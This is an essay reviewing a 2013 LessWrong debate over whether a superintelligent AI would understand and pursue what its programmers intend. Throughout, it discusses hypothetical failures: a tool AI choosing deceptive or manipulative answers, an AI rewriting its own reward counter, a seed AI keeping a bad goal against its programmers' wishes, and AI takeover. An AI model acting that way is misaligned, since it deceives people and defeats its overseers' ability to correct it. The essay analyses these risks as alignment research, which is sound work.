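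The objection is harder to answer if the machine's goal really is to make people happy. Loosemore's 2014 paper, subtitled *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, describes the machine with the drip as a "Nanny AI" that has good intentions and wants to make us happy, but whose programming has had unexpected consequences. If it does want that, it fails by its own standard when it puts miserable people on a drip, and so has its own reason to stop. In Bensinger's version, only the programmers have good intentions.

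A commenter on the paper thought this was why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. One side takes it as obvious that a goal includes all its detail, so the goal is "make humans happy" plus a petabyte of information on what that is. The other side finds it equally obvious that a goal is coarse, with the details left for the machine to investigate or for people to supply. If goals are coarse, a machine with the goal of making people happy would change what it tries to do as it learned more about happiness, and it would behave much more like the intent follower than the pleasure maximizer.

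Kruel asked what a machine told to maximise paperclips would do if its programmers forgot to specify their shape. Would it choose a shape at random, or conclude that shape was not part of its goal? Someone answered that the uncertainty is in the human's understanding of the program, not in the program itself, which follows its instructions step by step. If its scoring rule does not mention shape, every shape gets the same score, and the machine will make whichever takes the fewest resources. It would investigate the right shape only if someone had built it to treat the missing detail as something to find out and had given it a standard for deciding, such as what the programmers had in mind or what holds paper best.

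So whether a goal is coarse or fine depends on how people build the machine, and being rational does not settle it. Another commenter complained that MIRI's defenders treated goal stability as a universal truth when it depends on an AI's architecture. The complaint is fair, because an AI need not have a separate scoring rule that stays fixed while the rest of it changes. Its goals might well shift as it learns. But they could shift in many directions, so the programmers would still need a reason to expect a shift towards what they had meant.

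## Whether an AI can simply be told to do what we mean

If an AI won't care about its makers' intentions unless somebody gives it that goal, the obvious remedy is to do so. People new to the problem tend to suggest just telling the AI to do what we mean. Bensinger discussed what that instruction would require in the first main section of his post.

### Three routes

He lists three ways programmers might get an AI to serve people. On route A, they work out how sentences get their meaning, build an AI that follows the real meaning of its instructions, and then tell it, "Satisfy my preferences." On route B, they work out what a preference is and program the AI directly to find out what people prefer and act on it. On route C, they work out what people prefer and program those preferences into the AI.

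A patient might prefer two good years to five bad ones. On route C, the programmers must know this preference in advance and write it into the code, along with everyone else's. On route B, the code gives the AI a method for discovering preferences, perhaps from the choices patients make and what they say about them afterwards, and the AI learns about this patient later. On route A, the code covers English and obedience but contains nothing about preferences, so the AI has to work out from the words "satisfy my preferences" what a preference is, and then what this patient prefers.

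The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Indirect normativity* defines the term as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Route B does this, so Bensinger calls it indirect normativity, and he calls route C direct. He calls route A "indirect indirect normativity" because it adds another indirect step, in which the programmers point the AI to a sentence that refers to their preferences. He gives seven reasons for doubting that route A is easy, but doesn't argue that it is impossible.

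### How hard is it to understand an instruction?

Most of the seven concern language, and these have aged unevenly.

The first problem is that somebody has to code the understanding. Programmers can't begin by telling a seed AI to grasp the true meaning of their sentences, because it may not yet understand that instruction. They would be like a teacher who tells a class, in English, to start knowing English. In the thread, Bensinger asked why an AI too dumb to understand "make us happy" should be able to understand a longer sentence telling it to work out what that phrase means. The argument is hard to fault, since an AI's first grasp of language must come from something other than an instruction. But programmers don't have to write out the rules themselves. Engineers have since produced this understanding by training programs on enormous amounts of text.

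Bensinger's second worry was that meaning might be ten thousand separate problems, if brains encode different kinds of content in different ways. "The kettle is hot" describes something. "Could you pass the salt?" is a request, though it looks like a question about your abilities, and someone who says "I promise" isn't describing anything. A programmer writing the rules by hand might need a separate theory for each. This point depends more than the others on the program being written by hand, because a single training procedure has turned out to work for all three sentences, whether or not they have anything deep in common.

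The third point is that understanding an instruction often requires knowing what the speaker cares about. A babysitter told to "keep the children safe" does not lock them in a padded room, because she knows that their parents also want them to have fun and will accept a grazed knee. So an AI may be unable to understand "Be Friendly!" fully without a working account of human values, which route A was supposed to save the programmers from having to provide. Bensinger concludes that this route looks at least as hard as programming Friendliness, with an extra layer of indirection. His premise seems right, but it also supports his critics. If understanding English includes understanding what people value, then an AI that has learned English has also learned a good deal about human values.

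Fourth, Bensinger suggests that language might be harder than ethics. Because language evolved recently, it could be more of a patchwork than our values, vary more from person to person, or depend more on culture. For example, "quite good" is praise from most Americans but often faint praise from an Englishman, while both want to avoid burning to death. Bensinger says only that this is "not inconceivable", and it was always the weakest of the seven arguments. Programs now handle "quite good" without much trouble, and nobody has produced a finished ethics for comparison.

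Fifth, even if meaning is an easier problem than preference, it may still be extraordinarily difficult, because our concepts have no tidy definitions. Suppose a man asks a genie to rescue his mother. The woman who supplied the egg, the woman who gave birth to him and the woman who raised him may be three different people. Schneier on Security points out that whole requests are underspecified in much the same way.

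This is a problem for anyone who hopes to write the definitions down. It is less of a problem for a machine that learns concepts from examples, since children don't learn "mother" from a definition either. Strange cases are still a worry. Bensinger warns that we should not expect concepts to be consistent or stable over time, and a superintelligence could easily create situations in which our concepts give no clear answer. For example, if it scanned the man's mother and ran a perfect simulation of her, it is unclear whether it would have rescued her.

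His seventh and last point is that programmers cannot ask a superintelligence what code to build it from, because they must write the code before it exists. Parents likewise cannot ask their grown daughter how to bring her up. This holds however the AI learns English, although it matters less if weaker AIs can help during development.

### The "do" in "do what you're told"

In the sixth point, Bensinger grants the critics a seed AI that understands every sentence perfectly. Its programmers still have to make it *do* what they tell it, and he thinks the word "do" leaves "a lot of dangerous wiggle room."

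Suppose a roofer you've told to finish your roof by Friday runs short of slates, and your neighbour's roof has plenty. He could take those slates and still obey you, if obeying only means finishing the roof by Friday. To obey in the sense of acting as you would want, he also has to care about your other wishes, including the ones you never mentioned. A machine that obeys in this second sense needs a goal much like the one on route B.

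A commenter imagined an AI that had read all the available literature and learned in detail what people mean by words like "happy". Its programmers then tell it to give humans what they actually want. The commenter's answer to what the AI would do was "who knows?" It might have removed the code that made it follow commands, in which case it would treat the instruction as just more text it had read. Wording the instruction better would not help, which makes this the best of Bensinger's seven points.

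For support, he cites section 2 of Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between an "agent", an AI that acts, and a "tool", which only advises. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post that put this criticism up for discussion, gives his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It displays a route, which he can take or ignore.

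Karnofsky sketched a much more powerful tool in a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes, and reports the highest-scoring action without carrying it out.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody had said how this program would grasp what the user wanted, model the world, find good plans without trying every action, or explain the plan it chose. The line of code that turns a request into a utility function assumes a program that understands speakers as well as a person does, so it already contains most of route A.

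Explaining a recommendation is also harder than it seems. Suppose Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, tells you to move a pawn, and you ask why. A full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Or suppose the tool recommends a stretch of DNA that will produce a protein to cure cancer. No human can verify unaided that the protein will fold as the tool predicts.

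You might therefore require the tool to give only plans that people can understand, but then you have to decide how to score its explanations. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the tool answers that he will soon die, that this is unavoidable, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If you score answers by how good the outcome is instead of by accuracy, the tool may tell the patient something false because believing it will lead him to do what the tool counts as good. If you score them by how happy he ends up, you reward the tool for talking him into taking drugs.

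The tool in these examples only answers questions, but answering is also an action, and something in its code has to determine which answer it gives. Bensinger takes from the reply the point that a responsible answer depends on goals the speaker has left unstated. An AI that doesn't care about those goals may fail to answer responsibly even if it understands the question.

Yudkowsky did not say that any one of these failures was certain, and he allowed that an AI which only plans might be the best design. His examples also assume that the tool chooses its answers for their effect on the reader. Google Maps just searches a road network for a quick route and would show anybody the same one, so nothing in its design would lead it to frighten a driver into staying at home. It is much less clear that a program could cure cancer that way. Yudkowsky thought that a tool able to outdo humanity on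 hard problems would have to do original research and write its own code. He noted that even for the Rubik's Cube, researchers needed fifteen years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find a program that solves every position in 20.

### Asking the genie first

Jiro, whose comment Bensinger had quoted in the post, was not persuaded. The most coherent reply Jiro had received so far was that an AI follows its program, regardless of what it understands about what you really want. Jiro rejected this, arguing that you can always program the AI to obey verbal instructions, or talk to it and ask how it is going to make people happy.

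Someone in the earlier thread had already addressed verbal instructions. Spoken words are only input, and "do what I mean" affects a computer only if a programmer has made it respond to those words in the right way. Otherwise the AI might truthfully report that it runs a procedure called doWhatYouMean, even though that procedure doesn't do what you mean. Jiro objected that people kept confusing an AI that fails to understand with one that understands but doesn't always comply, and that each needs its own argument. The objection is fair, but so is the reply that if an AI understands but has no reason to comply, the programmer has to put the concept of "your intentions" into its goal, and nobody had said how.

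Jiro's other suggestion, asking the genie about its plans, is better. Jiro compared it to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people who talk to it take it for a person. Similarly, a wish would count as good if a human who questioned the genie decided it was good. Jiro pointed out, correctly, that people are better at asking questions as they go along than at writing a list in advance that covers every situation. Questioning the genie therefore removes much of the difficulty in Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, where the user has to foresee everything before pressing Enter.

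Another reader of that story proposed a similar repair, which leaves out the scanners and has the Outcome Pump keep resetting time until you type in a password, which you do once your mother is safe. A very odd stroke could still make you type the password anyway, or a gunman could force you to. The reader therefore added a random failsafe to limit how unlikely an event the pump could bring about. That limit matters a great deal, because the password protects you only while the pump is too weak to arrange the stroke.

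An indifferent genie might conceal bad consequences even from someone who questioned it well. Jiro assumed that only a malicious genie would do this, although someone had told Jiro, "you built the genie to grant wishes, not explain them." If the genie chooses its explanations by their results, as it chooses everything else, it will give whichever explanation gets the wish approved.

To close this gap, a commenter under Bensinger's post suggested programming an AI to write documents setting out every step of maximising happiness, instead of programming it to maximise happiness, so that people could check the plan for sanity. The AI would also lose points whenever it wrongly predicted its own actions or their consequences. Bensinger thought AIs of this kind were worth exploring, though much harder to build than the commenter suggested. He objected that the penalty would discourage the AI only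 from deceiving itself. The commenter answered that the AI would have to publish its predictions and a third party would compare them with what happened.

The commenter also asked why anyone would expect fooling every human being to be easier than doing what they mean, and what the AI would say if you asked it whether most people would approve of "happy pills". These questions have some force, because an AI that lied about its plans would have to keep its story consistent across many questions from people who could compare its answers. That makes many lies hard to sustain, but it does not help Viliam_Bur's patient, who received an accurate forecast.

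Asking an AI for answers is safer when people can check them. During the thread's digression on keeping an AI in a box, someone suggested giving it only problems such as factoring large numbers. People can check those answers by multiplying the factors together, so they don't need to trust the machine. A design for a Friendly AI is much harder to check, because people who could check it thoroughly would already know most of what they wanted to ask.

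Asking also takes time. Karnofsky had expected AI to develop naturally as software that makes suggestions, but Yudkowsky answered that most software doesn't work that way. A computer does not ask permission before it reallocates its memory, and trading programs place their orders within microseconds. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on Schneier's site, compares AI with the kings and generals who issued commands and were surprised by the results. It concludes that the main change is that commands are carried out faster and fewer people have to agree first. Jiro's safeguard requires somebody to agree first, and people will always be tempted to skip that step.

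### Would an order in English fail more gently?

Phil Goetz, who said he was one of the very few people on LessWrong with decades of experience building AI systems, gave a different argument for instructing an AI in plain English. He thought people on the forum always assumed the approach of turning "make me happy" into a formal specification, and had never compared it with just telling the AI in English.

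Goetz called a system formal if people could prove things about it without running it. He considered such systems brittle because, for example, a theorem prover with one false assumption can prove any falsehood. He therefore thought a formal specification of human happiness had some chance of working, but that any failure would be catastrophic. An order in English might fail too, but he expected the worst case to be closer to "With Folded Hands" than to an AI turning the world into paperclips. In that 1947 story by Jack Williamson, robots built to serve and protect people forbid everything risky and operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy.

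Goetz was comparing expected values, so the English order only had to be less disastrous on average, even if it was unreliable. The people in his example, Williamson's story, do survive, but it is not very reassuring. The robots follow a directive in plain English and still end up performing brain surgery on the discontented, which is close to the dopamine drip.

Goetz thought he was explaining Loosemore's position, but Loosemore denied it, saying his article had only dissected other people's claims and had not proposed a way to motivate an AI.

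Bensinger replied that Goetz had compared the wrong pair of routes. He could see why someone might prefer telling the AI in English to writing human values in by hand, but not why they would prefer it to programming the AI to find those values out. He also didn't think English would make the system less formal, because the AI "thinks in math" and would still construct its own formal representation of your words. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky did not want to define human pleasure in code either. His own proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), was a version of route B in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then act on that.

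Goetz's side then argued that a computer emulation of a human brain would count as an AI, and that people do not respond to requests in the brittle way a theorem prover would. They concluded that at least one possible AI would take orders sensibly. Someone answered that people take orders sensibly because they tend to care what the person asking wants, not because they are "some kind of 'informal system'". That seems right, since a con man interprets his victim's requests as flexibly as a friend would but doesn't care what the victim wants.

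Another commenter thought an order in English might fail worse than Goetz supposed. An AI given such an order would in effect maximise whatever it currently thinks the text requires. It could score higher by changing how it interprets English, so it would have a motive to misunderstand. At best, it would read "make everyone happy" as an instruction to set its own score to the largest number the computer can store.

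The reply to this was that an AI that is really trying to obey would judge possible futures by its current measure of success. Suppose an AI has orders to make paperclips, and can either make 1,000 of them or rewrite its paperclip counter to show a billion. If it judges both futures by the counter it has now, the rewrite scores 0, because that future contains no paperclips. If it judges each future by what the counter will show at the time, the rewrite scores a billion. The obedient AI uses the first method, so it leaves the counter alone. Someone added that Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had allegedly had something like this problem until it was prevented from modifying its own scoring.

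If an AI is told to make paperclips, its present way of counting them is good enough for scoring its plans. With an order like "satisfy my preferences", both ways of scoring have a problem. If the AI uses its present interpretation of the order, it has no reason to act on a better one later, so an early misreading could be permanent. If it uses whatever interpretation it will have in the future, it has a reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy.

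The AI can avoid both problems if it treats the meaning of the order as a fact about the speaker, which it may have misunderstood and cannot change by editing itself. But then its programmers have given it a goal that refers to what a person wants. This is route B, or very close to it.

### If the AI must learn language anyway

Two other commenters, Juno_Watt and Peterdjones, thought Bensinger was criticizing route A for requiring work that everybody had to do regardless. Juno_Watt answered most of his points by saying that everyone knows natural language is hard, but someone has to solve it anyway, because a machine that can't pass a Turing test is not a general AI.

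Juno_Watt described how this could work under the name "Loosemore architecture". The AI's utility function needs to contain little more than "understand English, and obey this directive", where the directive is to be friendly to humans. The programmers have to put the knowledge of what words mean somewhere, but the goal only has to refer to it. As the AI's English improves, it better understands what being friendly involves, and people can test its competence along the way. Juno_Watt also thought that a goal of understanding English was more constrained than a goal of being friendly in every way, so programmers could achieve the first without having implicitly solved the second.

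Bensinger rejected the premise about the Turing test. He argued that humans and aliens of about the same intelligence probably could not pass for each other, and that a general AI might likewise be bad at human conversation but good at many other things. Juno_Watt answered that an AI you can't talk to is of limited use and limited safety, since you can't tell it to stop, and objected that Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to be able to talk its way out of a box.

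Bensinger answered that the AI able to understand what we mean would be the superintelligence, but the programmers have to write the seed, the earlier AI that develops into it. He called this "a problem of sequence". Peterdjones replied, "Then solve semantics in a seed."

Bensinger pictured a seed AI that was excellent at writing software but poor at language, which was a reasonable guess in 2013. Developers have since built programs that learned both to write software and to follow plain English, largely from text. Bensinger also answered that if values are part of semantics, as Juno_Watt said, programmers should concentrate on that part, and this answer has held up better.

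Another weakness of Juno_Watt's design is that it makes understanding a goal. A commenter imagined programming an AI to "do what I mean when I say I'm happy". The AI prefers states of the world in which it understands what its user means, and after some time to learn, it also maximises happiness as it interprets the word. When the commenter switches it on, it "promptly rebuilds me to be easier to understand". The AI has read its instructions correctly and, because it is smarter than the commenter, has found a way to score highly that the commenter never considered.

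If programmers reward an AI for understanding a speaker for its own sake, the AI can succeed by making the speaker simpler. An AI that only used its understanding, without being rewarded for it, would have no reason to do this. The programmers could forbid the AI to change the speaker, but answering a question changes the person who asked it at least slightly, so they would have to specify which changes count.

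Kawoomba, who had argued that a superintelligence would understand people, ran into the same difficulty with a proposal to separate learning from obeying. At first, the AI's only goal would be to build better models of whatever it encountered, without affecting it. Once the models were very good, the AI would ask for new goals, and the programmers would tell it to adopt the goals they most wanted it to have.

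The replies focused on the phrase "without affecting it". An AI with the goal of disturbing the world as little as possible might kill everyone at once, because humans could otherwise fill the galaxy and give it far more to disturb. Kawoomba thought that a rule against large effects would still be easier to define than Friendliness, and suggested letting the AI listen to a copy of internet traffic that it could not alter. Another commenter proposed giving it a large archive of the internet and no connection. Another doubted that the AI would need a goal at this stage, because the part of a system that models the world can run without a part that chooses actions.

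These changes make the learning stage look fairly safe, but they don't change the final instruction. Someone asked why the programmers wouldn't put that instruction in from the beginning if they already knew what it would be, and concluded that the discussion had just reinvented CEV.

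## Whether a wiser AI would correct its first goal

Kawoomba's AI would learn about people first and then get its real goal from the programmers. A more ambitious plan is for the programmers to give the seed AI a rough goal and let it replace that goal with a better one once it is superintelligent. The idea is that the programmers don't understand human values well enough to write them down, but a superintelligence will.

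Bensinger thought the critical mistake in this reasoning was to treat the seed AI and the superintelligence as a single machine. A machine that understands human values starts from a goal that the programmers wrote long before it existed.

### How the first goal survives

The programmers know a great deal about software but only partly understand what people value, and they still have to write the seed AI's goal. If they use the measure of pleasure from the earlier example, they may suspect that something is wrong with it, but neither they nor the seed AI can identify exactly what.

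The seed then looks for ways to improve itself. Before it adopts a change, it has to predict what the changed version would do and decide whether that would be better or worse. Its only standard for "better" is the goal the programmers wrote. Building a successor is an action like any other, so the seed picks the successor with the highest expected score under its own utility function U, not under the successor's.

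Suppose one possible successor would keep the pleasure goal and put everyone on the dopamine drip, which yields 100 units of pleasure. Another would be Friendly and give people better lives, which yields 60. If the Friendly successor existed, it would strongly prefer its own plan. But it doesn't exist yet, so the seed compares 100 with 60 and builds the first. Each later version predicts better but makes the same comparison with the same U, so the goal stays the same.

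Eventually one of these AIs understands human values better than any human does. It could work out the whole theory of Friendliness and rewrite itself to follow it. It could also simulate its programmers well enough to know they would wish they had written the seed differently. But it still scores becoming Friendly at 60 and the drip at 100, so it would choose the drip.

### Telling the seed to become Friendly later

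The obvious fix is for the programmers to instruct the seed AI to drop its first values and become Friendly as soon as it is smart enough to understand Friendliness Theory. This is better than hoping the AI will change its values unprompted, because the instruction would give it a reason to change.

Bensinger objects that somebody has to write the rule in code. The seed doesn't yet know what the word "Friendliness" refers to, and he spells it "frend-lee-ness" to suggest how little a machine could learn from the label alone. The programmers therefore have to give the AI criteria for recognising the right theory. Suppose they tell it to adopt whichever theory of ethics most philosophers would accept after reading the case for it. A superintelligence could probably persuade most philosophers of almost any theory this way, so far too many theories would meet the criterion. If the programmers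 add that the case must be honest and fair, they have to define honesty and fairness. Bensinger thinks "we lose the world" if even one such criterion is slightly off.

Programmers don't need to know the whole answer before they can ask for it, although this argument implies they do. You can refer to the tallest person in Norway without knowing who it is, and a description can be much shorter than a full account of the thing it picks out. One commenter argued in the thread that it is a lot easier to program an AI to care about its programmers' true intentions than to write those intentions in. Bensinger could agree, since he did not rule out programming an AI to discover what people prefer. But he wrote, "The clever hack that makes further Friendliness research unnecessary is Friendliness." He meant that finding a description that picks out the right thing, and getting the AI to act on it,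 is the research that the critics hoped to skip.

Even a perfect description of the final goal leaves open what the AI does until it gets there. Another commenter suggested giving an AI the goal of finding the right goal. It would begin very uncertain, people would guide it, and it would be wary of making large changes. Someone replied by writing out the instruction this seemed to require: increase your capability without doing anything bad until you can solve the problem, then adopt the solution. The AI can't follow "without doing anything bad" unless it already knows a good deal about what is bad.

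The commenter answered that an uncertain AI could wait before acting, because getting the goal right matters more than getting it quickly. But this has the same problem as Kawoomba's "without affecting it", because an AI has to act to learn.

The commenter also wondered why the goal should be fixed, and proposed a more changeable one. The reply was that a goal that changes at random is much more likely to end up wrong than right, because there are vastly more wrong goals than right ones. If something steers the changes in a good direction, the programmers might as well make that direction the goal.

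### Would an AI really keep its goal?

The story of the seed assumes that the AI has an explicit goal, judges changes to itself by that goal, and preserves the goal through many rewrites.

People do protect some of their goals in this way. A commenter asked readers to think of someone they care about and imagine an experimenter repeatedly showing them that person's face while stimulating their brain's punishment centre, until they can't bear the sight of it. Most of us would refuse the procedure, even though we wouldn't miss the person afterwards, because we judge it by what we care about now.

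The other commenter replied that human goals change a great deal anyway. They had gone through puberty without noticing their brain resist it, and were content with the result. After a breakup, they would probably try to care *less* about a former boyfriend. These are good counterexamples to the idea that every intelligent creature protects its goals from change. But people can't read or edit the part of the brain that makes them care, and they couldn't have cancelled puberty if they had wanted to. A seed AI can rewrite itself, so it needs some way to decide which rewrites to make.

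The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had expected advanced AIs to have certain "drives", including one to protect their own utility functions. Kruel saw nothing intrinsically rational about this, so he denied that an AI would do it unless its programmers had explicitly built it to. He was right that the behaviour depends on the design. But if an AI uses its current goal to judge the outcomes it expects from rewriting itself, it will tend to keep that goal even if its programmers wrote no code to preserve it.

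Preserving a goal may also be difficult. One commenter argued that even if the scoring function were stored in read-only memory, the AI could replace every reference to it in the rest of its code with a reference to a different function. A cosmic ray could also flip a bit in memory and make a well-behaved AI dangerous. Someone replied that an AI clever enough to improve itself can predict what its changes will do, and will refuse any change whose effects it can't predict. The exception they described was an AI that can build a more powerful successor but can't predict what the successor would do with an altered goal, and doesn't realise that it should leave the goal alone. They doubted that this would be among the ten most likely ways for an AI to fail.

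There is also a mathematical obstacle, which comes up in the thread only in passing as "Löb's problem". Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, any formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. So the AI cannot give a general guarantee for a successor that reasons with the same system. It would have to build a successor that uses a weaker system, or accept something less than proof.

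The possibility that an AI's goal won't survive its rewriting of itself is a problem mainly for people trying to build a Friendly AI, who need its goal to last. It offers little comfort to anyone who has built an AI with a bad goal, because that goal would most likely change into another that takes no account of people. Even a proof that a goal would last forever would not show that it was a good one. A commenter worried that researchers might simplify the problem until they could prove something, and then find that they had proved the wrong thing.

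Bensinger seems to rely on both possibilities, that an AI would keep its first goal and that it might change it. In the story of the seed, the superintelligence still has the goal the programmers gave it. But when he explains why one can't approach Friendliness by degrees, he says that a half-good being that edits its moral drives may well become worse, whereas an AI that preserved its goals would stay half-good. He separated the two possibilities in a reply to Kruel. A seed might begin as a reasonable approximation of Friendliness and go wrong on the way to superintelligence because it was not yet smart enough to keep its values stable while it rewrote itself. Or its values might have been slightly wrong from the start and never change, but its new power would put it in situations where the flaws matter much more.

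### Why general AI might come first

Bensinger expected that people would be able to build a seed before they worked out Friendliness, which made the problem urgent. One reason was "research inertia", his name for the likelihood that most researchers would just go on making AI more capable. Yudkowsky was no more hopeful a few weeks after the post. According to *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a record kept by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, that he didn't expect this to change, and that MIRI's mission was therefore to handle it. His next step was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps putting the first draft on Facebook.

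Kruel expected ordinary competition to help make AIs do what people mean. An AI that keeps misunderstanding its users will lose to one that doesn't, so each generation of products should improve on the last. Bensinger answered that a machine can beat its rivals at satisfying people's short-term desires and still not serve their long-term ones. Companies can ignore that difference for years if the long term is far away, but he wrote that "the long run" will arrive very suddenly if there is an intelligence explosion.

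Bensinger's point about incentives is that intelligence serves almost any goal and Friendliness hardly any. For example, a company that wants to design drugs and a government that wants to break codes would both pay for an AI that plans better, but neither needs an AI that could safely have unlimited power for that work. A commenter thought Friendliness might even be a handicap. An AI with the goal "maximise X" has more options than one with the goal "maximise X while remaining Friendly", so it might take off slightly sooner and disable the other. This assumes that the two start level and that some of the options the Friendly AI gives up would have helped it take off sooner. But a project that customers and governments trusted might get more money and computers, which could easily matter more.

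### An AI that cares approximately

Near the top of the thread, a commenter asked Bensinger about a possibility his post had not addressed, that an AI might not need to care *perfectly* about what its programmers intend. Suppose they can get it to care approximately, and explosive self-improvement is either preventable or impossible for economic reasons. They could then use the AI fairly safely to solve various problems, possibly including how to control such AIs better and, eventually, how to build a Friendly one.

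The best objection to the argument about the seed is that programmers might ask a weaker AI for advice on it, use the answers to build a better AI, and then ask that one. They wouldn't need advice from the superintelligence the seed will become, which doesn't exist yet.

Bensinger gave part of an answer when he wrote to another commenter that people can safely use AIs of low intelligence to help with Friendliness Theory, but that such AIs may not be smart enough to get it right. He thought more intelligent AIs would be more useful but more dangerous, because nobody had solved Friendliness yet. He allowed that "stupid and non-explosive" AIs might help humans prove that a superintelligence would be Friendly before they built it.

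The dilemma leaves out a possible middle case, in which an AI is clever enough to make real progress on the problem but still too weak to overpower anyone. People could get a great deal of help from such an AI if it took ten years to pass through that range, but no useful help if it took an afternoon.

A commenter imagined programmers asking for this help from an AI that is at the high end of human intelligence and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. They ask how they could make it friendlier, and it replies that it doesn't know what they mean, because they don't really know either. They then ask how much smarter it would have to be to give an answer they would approve of if they could see the results. An honest reply would be useful, especially if it was "much smarter than you could control".

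Trusting an AI to tell you how to build a Friendly AI doesn't always require it to be Friendly already, though a commenter elsewhere in the thread argued that it does. People take good advice from doctors and engineers all the time without thinking it would be safe to give them unlimited power.

Later writers on AI safety developed the idea of building a deliberately limited AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out particular tasks with bounded effort, and contrasts it with one that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative. The limited AI can consult its user before and during a task. It also doesn't need to be as powerful as possible, whereas the autonomous one would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Arbital adds that consulting the user depends on the AI recognising that the situation is ambiguous. An AI that cares only approximately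 about what people want may be confident in exactly the cases where it is wrong.

In his post, Bensinger treats Friendliness as an all-or-nothing target, but he was less strict in the thread. When someone doubted that programmers have intentions coherent enough for an AI to care about, he replied that approximations are fine "in the cases where they don't ruin everything forever." He thought a world that was decently fun, rather than overwhelmingly fun, would still be pretty good. He was much less worried about missing the centre of the target than about missing it altogether, because he thought futures with any lasting value were already very hard to achieve.

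The other commenter was not impressed by the remark about approximations, since it comes close to saying that an approximation is acceptable if it is not unacceptable. That is fair, but Bensinger's two positions are consistent. He can accept an imperfect *outcome* and still think that small errors in the *goal* usually lead to terrible ones. If an AI's goal is a rough version of human values, the outcome could be slightly flawed or terrible, depending on what is missing from the goal and how much power the AI has to act on the rest.

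### If improvement is gradual

One of the first replies to the post challenged its opening line, which says we would expect an AI smart enough to be dangerous to be smart enough to know how to make itself safe. The commenter pointed out that humans are clearly dangerous but often can't make themselves safe even when they try, like the doctors in Molière's plays, who meant no harm when they prescribed bloodletting. Bensinger agreed. He said he had linked the two abilities because he was assuming an AI that had gone through an intelligence explosion, so both would arrive at essentially the same time on a human timescale.

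People were already arguing about that assumption. Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson had debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of essays and again in person in 2011. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reconstructed the institute's case from two main premises: that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably take off very fast, and that human values are so complex and fragile that the resulting AI would probably not keep humans around. He thought the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted these premises, but he did not accept them.

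If improvement is gradual, the seed's first goal need not be final. Suppose developers inspect each new version and have an even chance of noticing a particular flaw in its goal. The flaw survives one inspection half the time, but it survives ten only about once in a thousand times, provided the inspections are independent. They might not be. If the AI's behaviour gives no sign of the flaw while the AI is weak, the developers will miss it all ten times for the same reason.

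Kruel thought that developers would catch an unfriendly seed because it would not be clever enough to hide its plans, but it may not have any plans to hide. Bensinger said we should no more expect the seed to know whether the superintelligence will be Friendly than expect its programmers to know. Another commenter said that an AI could appear friendly by accident, and that good behaviour without power does not guarantee good behaviour with it, citing politicians as an example.

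Gradual improvement also has a danger, which follows from the point about Molière's doctors. For a long period, many people would be using AIs that could do serious harm but did not yet know how to make themselves safe.

Unlike in Bensinger's picture, people today still decide what to train the next AI system to do, even though AI systems write much of the software that goes into their successors. People can therefore revise the goal between versions. They will lose that opportunity if they hand the decision to the AI, even if progress is slow. A fast takeoff would make it harder to keep, because there would be less time to examine each version before the next one arrived.

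Today's systems also learn about human values earlier than Bensinger's seed AI, which understood them only after it had become a superintelligence. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that the early training of these systems consists largely of human writing, so they have to understand concepts like "helpfulness" and "honesty" at a very early stage. When developers try to give such a system the goal of being honest, it already understands the word. The essay grants that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, and cites Bensinger's phrase about the genie. But developers can now work on the motivation while the system is still weak enough to correct, which Bensinger's programmers could not do.

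## The objection that one set of programmers builds both abilities and goals

Alexander Kruel expected developers to correct an AI's motivation as a routine part of their work. He thought that programmers decide both what an AI can do and what it will do, and that in both cases they are trying to get it to behave as they want. He therefore thought the disaster Bensinger described required an odd mixture of skill and incompetence, because the programmers would have to make a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity but fail to make it use that intelligence without killing everyone.

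Bensinger agreed that the difference between what an AI can do and what it will do isn't very profound, and said his argument shouldn't depend on it. He based the argument instead on a claim about which kind of error people are likely to find and fix.

### The robot student

Kruel borrowed a test for general intelligence from Ben Goertzel, in which a robot enrols at a human university, takes classes as people do and gets its degree. Kruel imagined the robot trying to kill a student who was blocking its way to a classroom. He accepted that the robot would only be following its programming, and that its makers would have been wrong about what their code would do. But he thought people who made that error would make others too. For example, the robot might mistake its own arm for the student's during the fight and break it.

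He saw no relevant difference between the two errors. It is already very difficult to get a robot through a university full of people without it damaging itself or ruining its chances of a degree. He argued that getting it not to strangle the other students is no harder than getting it to take the stairs instead of jumping from the fourth floor.

Kruel may well be right if we think of both as rules that a programmer has to write. Bensinger answered that a robot would have to be stupid not to realise that it is injuring someone, but an intelligent robot could still be willing to do it. Jumping from the fourth floor would make a robot worse at getting almost anything it might want, while strangling a student may not, depending on what the robot wants.

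### Which errors get corrected

Bensinger's third reason for expecting general AI to arrive before Friendliness was what his post called "incremental approachability". If an AI has a false picture of its surroundings, he wrote, "reality will bite back", because its plans will fail. But an AI that places no value on people's well-being may still succeed at everything it tries to do, and he asked how anyone could enforce our morality on it.

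Kruel argued that an AI has to solve at least *N* problems correctly to take over the world, so its makers must have succeeded *N* times at making it intelligent in pursuit of a stupid goal. He asked whether this was more likely than their building an AI that fails to achieve the stupid goal because it also does other stupid things.

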